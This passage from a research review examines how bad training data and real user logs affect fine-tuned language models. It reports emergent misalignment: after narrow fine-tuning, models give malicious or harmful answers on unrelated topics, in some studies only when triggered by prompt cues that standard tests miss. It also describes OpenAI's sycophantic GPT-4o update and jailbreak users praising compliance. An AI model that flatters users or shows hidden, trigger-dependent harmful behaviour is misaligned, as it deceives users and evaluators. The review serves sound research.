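Studies of harmful answers find effects at lower shares. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) used 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10% to 30% had harmful answers. The fraction of the fine-tuned model's responses that were harmful rose notably at 10% and kept rising as the share increased. The helpfulness score barely changed, from 0.511 with no harmful answers to 0.504 with 30%, so a developer who measured only helpfulness would have missed the problem.

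*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) mixed harmful examples into 1,000 training examples for Llama3-8B. The harmless examples were school mathematics. As the harmful share increased, the harmfulness score after ordinary SFT rose from 2.2 to 16.2, then to 57.3 and 71.3. Accuracy in mathematics fell only from 41.1% to 37.1%.

The overall share of bad data is a poor guide to how a mixture like this affects the model. The relevant figure is the share of harmful requests that had harmful answers, which was presumably close to 100% from the start, since the rest of the data was mathematics. Adding more of these examples gave the model more training on the same behavior. Ouyang and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, contained both correct and incorrect answers within the same domain.

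Responses can also be bad without being harmful. When *ReSURE* (2025) added normal and low-quality dialogues to a high-quality set used for ordinary SFT, scores fell by 0.75 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a model judge marks out of ten, and by 0.90 on an extended version.

### Emergent misalignment

The tests described so far resembled the bad training data. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

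In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in health, law, car maintenance and other fields. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per field and three responses to each question: one correct, one obviously incorrect and one subtly incorrect. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts, and counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

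Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect examples in a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, and found that mild misalignment appeared at 75% for insecure code and at 25% for subtly incorrect health advice. In similar tests on their own models, Ouyang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in finance or law with 10% or 25% incorrect data, and almost none at 50%. At 90%, the misalignment rate was between 22.5% and 46.5%. Their coding models showed none at any share. The tests at temperature 0 may have missed behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. Their published health results repeat the finance figures, so they can't be checked against the 25% threshold that Wang and colleagues found for health.

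In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on subtle errors produced slightly more broad misalignment than training on obvious ones. Part of this difference may come from the measurement. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader classed as incoherent and the researchers replaced with new samples.

Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature became more active with only 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already contains such characters,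 and that making one of them more prominent is an easy way to lower the loss on bad advice. This fits the view, discussed in the previous section, that a model infers what kind of character would write its training data.

The effect was easy to reverse, at least on these tests. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its responses were misaligned, which was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. They say in their summary that 200 benign examples fully suppress the misalignment. On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

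### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Low scores on standard tests can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even with 90% insecure code. The researchers also tested prompts that looked more like the coding data, by adding an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. On these prompts, with only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

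Raising the insecure share from 20% to 90% brought GPT-4o only to 25.0%, and GPT-4.1 to 43.3%. The models may have treated code and chat as separate contexts. All the code was insecure, whatever its share of the dataset, so the good chat examples would not have taught the model to behave well when a prompt looked like a coding task. Wang and colleagues had mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so the model could not tell from the type of request which kind of answer to give.

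The cue can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked for help with boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Training on a log whose bad responses cluster in a few subjects could have a similar effect, which a general safety test might not detect.

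Further training on good data did not fully remove these hidden effects. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o looked almost normal on the standard questions. When the prompt included the coding instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. The original model's rate was zero.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different doubt about recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In their first experiment, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it from the second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in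 length also largely explained the rapid recovery. Their main experiments cover one model and one subject, and don't show that length explains Wang and colleagues' results with secure code. Recovery experiments still need good and bad answers of similar length, because otherwise they may measure a change of style rather than recovery.

### How general the effect is

Most later studies of emergent misalignment trained only on bad examples, so they show the effect of a 100% share. Even at that share, results vary widely between models and datasets.

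In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned two versions each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and compared how they completed 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed this effect clearly. Only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and three others showed it in one of the two runs.

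They also saved copies of the models during training. In 5 of the 7 runs with misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% by step 8 of 40. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate is useful to a developer who wants the narrow behaviour without its side effects. For someone with mixed data, stopping early would prevent the spread to other subjects but leave the original fault in place, because the models had by then learned to write insecure code.

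The results were much less reassuring for bad medical advice, which made all 12 open models misaligned, usually early in training. Schreiber and Goldstein could never avoid this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. They point out that advice about patient safety is close to what their test measures, so part of the effect may be ordinary generalization from one kind of harmful advice to another.

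Insecure code may be a weak cause of misalignment in open models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with only one or a few billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the effects of four datasets on Qwen2.5. The model gave misaligned answers 21.7% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous advice about extreme sports, while insecure code had almost no effect. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four, so obvious harm in the data doesn't predict how much misalignment it will cause.

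Individual bad examples also differ in how much misalignment they cause. Paulo and colleagues estimated the influence of each piece of bad career advice on the misalignment of OLMo 3 7B, then retrained the model on selected parts of the data. Training on all 5,900 examples gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Training on one selection of about 300 examples (5%) gave up to 60%, and training on another of the same size gave 20%. The more influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but these traits explained only part of the difference. Two datasets with the same share of bad responses can therefore have quite different effects.

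The way researchers measure misalignment adds further uncertainty. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that tracks eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after it, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

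A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues applied this to 8 open models and 13 datasets, with one training run for each combination. They compared the results with the single misalignment rate, based on eight questions, that most earlier studies used. That rate tracked the average size of the change well, but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. A threshold such as "25% bad data" therefore depends on the test, and a broader test might find harm at a lower share of bad data.

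The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Schreiber and Goldstein had found a strong relation, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Both findings can be right, because the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters and the correlation for code depends mostly on models above 200 billion. The fine-tuning method also left many of Qwen3.8-27B's components unchanged, which may explain its near-zero result.

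### When the data contains no bad responses

Fine-tuning can make bad responses more likely even when the training data contains none. Hong, Lee and Thorne showed this in a pilot study for a new training method (*ORPO*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset that has a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

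Fine-tuning on good replies can also make bad replies more likely. A pretrained model gives most of its probability to text that is not an assistant's reply, and fine-tuning shifts much of that probability to replies, both good and bad. Suppose that, for some prompt, good replies start with 1% of the probability, bad replies with 1% and other text with 98%. Fine-tuning on good replies might change this to 60%, 30% and 10%. Good replies would then be twice as likely as bad ones, but bad replies would be 30 times as likely as before.

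Hong and colleagues attribute the result to cross-entropy having no penalty for rejected responses. The loss does lower the probability of the alternatives to each observed token, as the first section showed, but only at that position. If a rejected reply has 60 tokens and departs from the preferred one at the fifth, the loss directly lowers the probability of its fifth token. The remaining 55 tokens follow a beginning that isn't in the preferred data, so no term in the loss applies to them. They still become more likely if they share the vocabulary, tone and format of the good replies, because the same parameters produce both.

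With unlimited data and a model that could fit it exactly, the probability of the rejected responses would fall to zero, because they are absent from the data. The pilot was far from those conditions, and OPT-350M had a lot to learn about dialogue in general. The effect may well be weaker in a model that is already a competent assistant. To remedy the problem, Hong and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours the preferred response over the rejected one. This term requires each response to be labelled as preferred or rejected.

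### Invented errors and natural ones

Most of these experiments used bad responses that a model had written on request. This lets researchers change the correctness of the responses while keeping the prompts, the writer and the size of the dataset the same. Any difference in the results must then come from correctness or something that changes with it.

But a model asked for wrong answers can produce text that contains more than errors. Wang and colleagues describe many of their obviously incorrect responses as cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, and suggest that fine-tuning may pass on the misalignment of the prompt that produced them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. So broad misalignment doesn't require a malicious writer, although rewarding errors consistently is different from having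 some errors in a log.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data. Broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This suggests that everyday mistakes are less likely to produce a malicious character than thousands of deliberately bad answers on one subject. Everyday mistakes could still do harm, since a model can learn to be careless or flattering without becoming malicious.

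Responses with natural errors often contain much correct work. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), model graders found most of the intermediate reasoning correct in samples of 10,000 reasoning attempts that had ended in a wrong answer. Training on data that included such attempts gave an average score of 43.7 on general reasoning, compared with 43.4 for a version with more distinct correct attempts. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested the opposite case, wrong reasoning with right final answers. Small models trained on such data often kept most of their accuracy, scoring 79.3% in one comparison against 82.9% for ordinary SFT. Marking a whole response as "bad" would not show whether the reasoning or the final answer was wrong.

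Real mistakes also have a structure that random ones lack. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) sorted 601 wrong solutions from a trained model and found that 93.5% fit one or more of six types of error. Early mistakes usually carried through to the end. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted one to four artificial errors into 20% of the solutions to multiplication and sudoku problems. It trained small models to notice and correct these errors, but not to produce the wrong steps. The models did not learn to correct their own mistakes, possibly because these looked different from the inserted ones.

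It also matters which questions have wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues drew correct and incorrect examples at random, so hard questions were no more likely than easy ones to have a wrong answer. In a log, bad responses are probably concentrated on hard questions. Even if only 25% of the responses in the log are bad, the experiments with 75% or 90% incorrect data may be the better comparison for the hardest questions.

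## What real conversation logs contain

The share of good and bad responses in a deployment log is unknown, unlike in a mixture a researcher makes for an experiment, and nobody can check a million conversations by hand. Studies of public logs show that judging responses by users' reactions, with complaints marking the bad ones and thanks or silence marking the good ones, works much less well than one might hope.

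### Two public logs

Most of this research uses two datasets. The first, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Users talked to two free chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. They needed no account but had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses in about 76% of the conversations. Only 41% of the conversations went beyond one user message and one response. In a sample of 1,000, a category covering creative writing and general assistance made up 62% of first requests, while coding made up 7%.

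Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* on their own website between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones. The site offered 25 models, but 49% of the conversations are with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chatbot that was the default, and 0.7% are with GPT-4. Most of the responses therefore come from models that were weak even in 2023. Zheng and colleagues consider the prompts valuable on their own and suggest that other models could write new answers to them.

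Neither log is a random sample of how people use AI. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test models, and some groups of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that release, and that much of the traffic in them isn't really conversation. The paper avoids most of this traffic by using only data from before September 2024.

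Both logs also contain many improper requests. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages and 6.6% of responses as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a moderation tool that misses many cases flagged 5% of conversations. Models responded to such requests very differently. Vicuna-13B received flagged messages in 15,925 conversations and gave flagged responses in 13,463. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the numbers were 831 and 53.

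### How often users complain

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to search WildChat for signs of user satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4o checked every user message in 148,715 multi-turn conversations against nine criteria for each. For example, thanks and praise counted as satisfaction, and pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision counted as dissatisfaction.

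Across all 148,715 conversations, GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from conversations that contained feedback, and users who give feedback are mostly unhappy. At least 71% of the conversations with either signal contained dissatisfaction, and the share is higher if some contained both. Later papers sometimes cite this work for the finding that users were dissatisfied in more than half of conversations, which is right for WildFeedback but not for the full set. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite it this way when they explain why ordinary SFT on WildFeedback made a model worse.

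The rate of visible complaints across a whole log is even lower, because a conversation with only one user message can't include a complaint about the response. If 41% of conversations have a follow-up and 9.1% of those contain dissatisfaction, the overall rate is about 4%.

GPT-4o missed many complaints, however. To check its labels, human annotators labelled 50 conversations containing more than 500 messages. GPT-4o found 48.4% of the messages that they labelled as expressing dissatisfaction, and 83.3% of its flags were correct. In the larger set, it had flagged 4.4% of all messages. Correcting for both kinds of error suggests that about 7.6% of messages expressed dissatisfaction (4.4% × 0.833 / 0.484). This estimate is rough because the check was small and the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on dissatisfaction had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by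 chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a correctly identified complaint may be weak evidence that the response was bad. Annotators labeled half of the dissatisfaction as requests for revision or repeated questions, 19% as factual errors, and about 10% as open annoyance or anger. "Make it shorter" is a request for revision, but the original response may have been a good answer to a prompt that didn't mention length.

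### A closer reading of follow-ups

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) has the most detailed annotation. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one of the LMSYS conversations because of an annotation error. They labelled each message as positive feedback, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, saying the response was wrong, saying so and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information.

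Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their kappa was 0.74 for distinguishing positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 for all six categories. People can therefore agree fairly well on whether a user approved, but somewhat less well on what was wrong.

The table shows how many user messages contained feedback at each point in a conversation:

| User message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
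|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Almost all of this feedback was negative. People who got what they wanted had little reason to keep writing, so long conversations may be mostly attempts to fix an earlier answer.

These rates are many times higher than those of Shi and colleagues, partly because Liu and colleagues used a broader definition that includes any rephrasing or request for more information. The choice of conversations also matters, since the LMSYS ones came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The WildChat ones average more than five follow-ups each, compared with about 1.5 for WildChat as a whole, although Liu and colleagues describe them as a random sample. The table is therefore useful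 for comparing early and late messages in long conversations, but not for estimating how common feedback is in an entire log.

Reading follow-ups by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues also tested an automatic detector, the small model GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that included worked examples. On short excerpts from the earlier study, every message it flagged contained feedback, and it found 69% of the messages that did. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 36% of the feedback (its recall). Flagging every message would have done better, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, because about two-thirds of the messages in that test contained feedback.

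The detector was also poor at telling criticism from praise. In a second test with three categories, only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback were negative, and only 26% of those it labelled as positive were positive. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the averages reported for this test imply that only about a quarter of messages contained feedback, compared with two-thirds in the first test. A stronger model would probably do better, but a developer who used these labels to remove criticised responses would have removed many that no user had criticised and kept many that users had.

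Ignoring the complaint and keeping the response that came after it would apparently still leave many responses that are no better than the first attempt, even though the model had been told what was wrong. Liu and colleagues compared the two responses with a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people would prefer. Given the user's complaint, the reward model scored the second response higher 74% of the time in WildChat, but only 58% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where the models were weaker.

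### Silence

Most bad responses may draw no complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat had labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Claude Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 63% of the annotated conversations. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

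The invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to questions the user hadn't quite asked. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user left abruptly without explanation.

About 86,800 of the conversations had no visible or mixed failure, so the user had not objected to anything. Opus 4.6 still found a failure in 49,368 of them, or 57%. On this estimate, a developer who treated silence as approval would be wrong about most of these conversations.

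The estimate depends on what the annotators counted as a failure. They first marked signals in each message, such as user frustration or implicit refusal by the model, and then judged the conversation from a summary of those signals. With this procedure, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same label for whether and how a conversation failed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. When they labeled the transcripts directly, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. High agreement between two models given the same summary shows that the procedure is consistent, but both could make the same mistakes. The walkaway type is especially doubtful because a satisfied user may also leave without saying anything. The 63% is a share of conversations, so a long conversation with one bad response counts as a failure even if its other responses were good.

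WildChat's models are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 prompts from single-turn conversations. Failures became much less common, which is encouraging for anyone who trains on recent logs. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design almost guarantees this, since a single-turn conversation has no later message in which a user could complain. The original conversations with more than one turn are better evidence. In those, 50% of failures were invisible, so even users who kept talking often didn't mention the problem.

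### Corrections, refinements and new requests

When users do write back, a single message can make several different kinds of points. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sorted these points for a training method called SLIFT. A language model split each follow-up into separate points and compared each one with the original request. A point was a correction if every valid answer to the request would have to satisfy it. It was an optional refinement if it suited the request but a valid answer could do without it. Anything else, such as an unrelated new task or a vague reaction, gave no usable guidance for improving the answer.

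Suppose a user asks for a short explanation and gets a long one with a factual error. The user points out the error, asks for a shorter version, suggests an analogy with a kitchen, and then requests a poem about something else. The first two are corrections, the analogy is a refinement, and the poem is a new task. Only the corrections show that the original response was bad.

Li, Pan and colleagues used two different models to sort WildFB, a set of feedback taken from WildChat. The models labeled 18–19% of the points as corrections, 43–44% as optional refinements, and 38% as unusable. A separate model checked samples of these labels and agreed with 83–85% of them. WildFB contains only follow-ups that earlier researchers had selected as feedback, so corrections probably make up a smaller share of all follow-ups in a log.

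Li, Pan and colleagues also asked how often the first piece of feedback on a task was good enough to learn from. They compared WildFB with MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user. A model judged whether the feedback was about the response, made a complaint that the response supported, was specific, and gave the assistant something to act on.

| Feedback on the first response | Real users | Simulated users |
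|---|---|---|
| About the response | 73.2% | 98.1% |
| About the response and supported by it | 64.0% | 97.4% |
| About the response and specific | 54.9% | 97.7% |
| Meets all four conditions | 50.4% | 97.0% |

The two datasets contain different kinds of tasks, but this explains little of the gap. Matching them by task type and by whether the answer could be checked objectively changed the last row to 54.0% and 96.7%. Simulated users read the whole response and say clearly what they want, whereas real users lose interest, change the subject or write vague replies such as "no, the other one". A training method that works with simulated feedback may therefore do much worse on a real log.

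Feedback also covers some tasks better than others. Coding made up 23% of the tasks in WildFB, compared with 7% in the sample that Zhao and colleagues took from WildChat. The two studies used different categories, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in this direction makes sense. Users who run faulty code get an error message they can paste into the chat, but they may never find out that a summary of a report is wrong. Developers who dropped every response that drew a complaint would therefore probably remove a larger share of the faulty code than of the faulty summaries.

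### Pleased users and good responses

A thank-you is good evidence that the user was pleased, weaker evidence that the response was good, and still weaker evidence that a model should respond the same way to other people. A user might thank the assistant for a confident but false answer about tax law. Users can also be dissatisfied with a good response. About 5% of the dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues' annotators found came from users with unrealistic expectations, who wouldn't accept what the model could or couldn't do. The kitchen analogy may have suited the person who asked for it, but a model that put kitchen analogies into every explanation would be tiresome.

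Praise in these logs is an especially unreliable sign of a good response. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 6,000 user prompts, half from each log. In each half, a third of the prompts were followed by praise, a third were followed by criticism and a third were chosen at random. In both logs, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Some of the praise was part of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) and encouraged the model to go further.

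The difference in toxicity was small, and praise followed different kinds of prompts in the two logs. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that preceded praise scored lowest on a measure of how specific, complex and realistic they were, and many were jailbreaks. In WildChat they scored highest by a small margin, possibly because users were thanking the model for help with demanding work. Refusals explain little of the criticism, since they made up less than 3% of responses in both logs and were about equally common before praise, before criticism and in the random sample.

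A developer who selected praised responses for SFT would get some excellent answers and some that the model should never have given. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning from follow-ups could likewise reward evasive, misleading or policy-violating answers, and that users could exploit this deliberately. Shi and colleagues saw the same danger in WildFeedback. When they had models write improved responses based on what users had asked for, they added an instruction to keep the responses safe, though they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

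OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained that May that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

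The tests before release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update used reinforcement learning rather than SFT, but the ratings would cause the same kind of trouble in SFT if a developer used them to choose which responses to train on.

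An alternative is to pay outsiders to judge conversations. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, summarising a 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to grade real ChatGPT conversations. They judge whether a response answers the question and mark it down for sycophancy, a patronising tone or claims to personal experience. Reviewers have no stake in being flattered, so they should catch some responses that please users for the wrong reasons. This depends on clear standards, though, and one reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The contractors also flag only obvious factual mistakes and don't check other facts, so a false answer that fooled the user could easily fool them too.

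## Fine-tuning directly on logged conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a training method that learns from users' follow-ups. To check that its gains didn't come simply from imitating the logged responses, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model that already works well as an assistant, on the responses in WildFeedback, a log of real conversations. They used the standard SFT loss and kept the earlier turns of each conversation in the prompt. They tried four learning rates and reported the best.

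| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a judge model prefers the answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| IFEval | How often the answer follows instructions that a program can check | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Judged answers to difficult maths and coding requests | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions, answered with written reasoning | 58.1 | 51.2 |

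Training the model to imitate the logged responses halved its AlpacaEval score and cut its score on the hard prompts by about two-thirds. The log did contain something useful, because the researchers' own method, applied to the same model and conversations, raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.2 points and lowered none of the other three benchmark scores by more than 1.2 points.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer two explanations: the responses came from older models, and users were dissatisfied with many of them. A third explanation is that the responses were off-policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 write differently from Qwen3-4B, and training it on their text could disrupt its existing behavior even if every response were good.

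A change in style can greatly lower benchmark scores. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 short factual answers. Their scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, but changed by no more than three points on a fifth, which determines the model's choice from the probabilities of the answer options. The models had apparently kept their knowledge but had started to answer tersely, skipping the reasoning or breaking the required format. On one benchmark, the share of answers that the grading program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. All four benchmarks in the table above require written answers, so a similar change could have affected all of them.

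A cleaner experiment would take responses from one model, say GPT-3.5 Turbo, and have careful graders sort them into a good set and a bad set. The sets would contain equal numbers of responses, with similar lengths and topics, so any difference between models trained on them would come from quality. Qwen3-4B could also rewrite both sets in its own words without changing the content, and comparing models trained on the original and rewritten versions would measure the effect of style. No published study appears to have done all of this with WildFeedback, but several have done parts of it with other data.

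### Good and bad responses from the same model

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemma-2-9b-it write five responses to each instruction in a large set. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst of each five, which gave them two datasets with the same prompts and number of responses, all written by the same model. They then fine-tuned two small models on each dataset and averaged the models' scores on AlpacaEval and an earlier version of ArenaHard.

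| Training responses | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| One random sample | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Worst of five | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the worst responses lowered the score by about 1.7 points compared with training on random ones, while training on the best raised it by less than one point. This comparison probably understates the harm of bad responses, since the worst of five attempts by a competent model may still be decent. Changing which model wrote the responses had a much larger effect. In a separate comparison with other prompts, the Llama model scored 5.7 after training on responses from GPT-4 and 16.2 after training on responses from Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's responses did badly because they were shorter, and the judge models tend to give shorter responses lower scores.

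The difference between training on good and bad responses is even smaller for reasoning data. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used a program to sort 48,000 long reasoning attempts at maths problems into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Models trained only on the incorrect attempts improved almost as much in maths as those trained on the correct ones, and did about equally well in science, coding and general reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a model's attempts that ended in a wrong answer could even be better training data than correct solutions written by people. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like the model also improved results.

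Much of a long attempt can be sound even if its final answer is wrong. A chat response that invents a court case contains much less worth learning, so these results don't show that the bad responses in a log are safe to imitate.

### The author's style

*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) compares models as sources of training responses to realistic prompts. Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open models answer the user messages in WildChat. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training, on 250,000 conversations from one of these models at a time. Across the six source models they compared in detail, the fine-tuned model's AlpacaEval score ranged from 13.4 to 41.0. Larger source models did not reliably lead to higher scores, and the largest of the six led to the lowest.

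The fine-tuned models closely matched the style of the models whose responses they were trained on. On 80 test questions, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times, and the model trained on its responses used it 808 times. For Llama-3.3-70B and its student, the counts were 406 and 331. Strengths in particular subjects didn't carry over in the same way. On six benchmarks, the better of these two original models had the better student only half the time, as chance would predict. Mixing responses from several models gave roughly the average of their separate results, much as the mixture result would suggest.

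*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) came closest to the rewriting experiment. It started with GPT-4.1 responses that expressed a chosen trait, such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B then rewrote them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit, and Qwen3.5-4B trained on the rewrites. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its accuracy on graduate-level science questions when it had done the rewriting itself. Rewrites by the stronger Sonnet-5 also lowered accuracy, but rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Qwen model, lowered it about as little as Qwen3.5-4B's own. Accuracy seems to have depended more on how closely the text resembled Qwen3.5-4B's writing than on how capable the rewriter was. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the trait more strongly than Qwen3.5-4B's own.

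Other work is consistent with this. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), the learner forgot less during SFT when a model trained for the task rewrote the demonstrations in the learner's style. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports that SFT on multi-step reasoning made Google's Gemma worse, and that reasoning from the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro hurt Gemma more than Gemma's own reasoning did.

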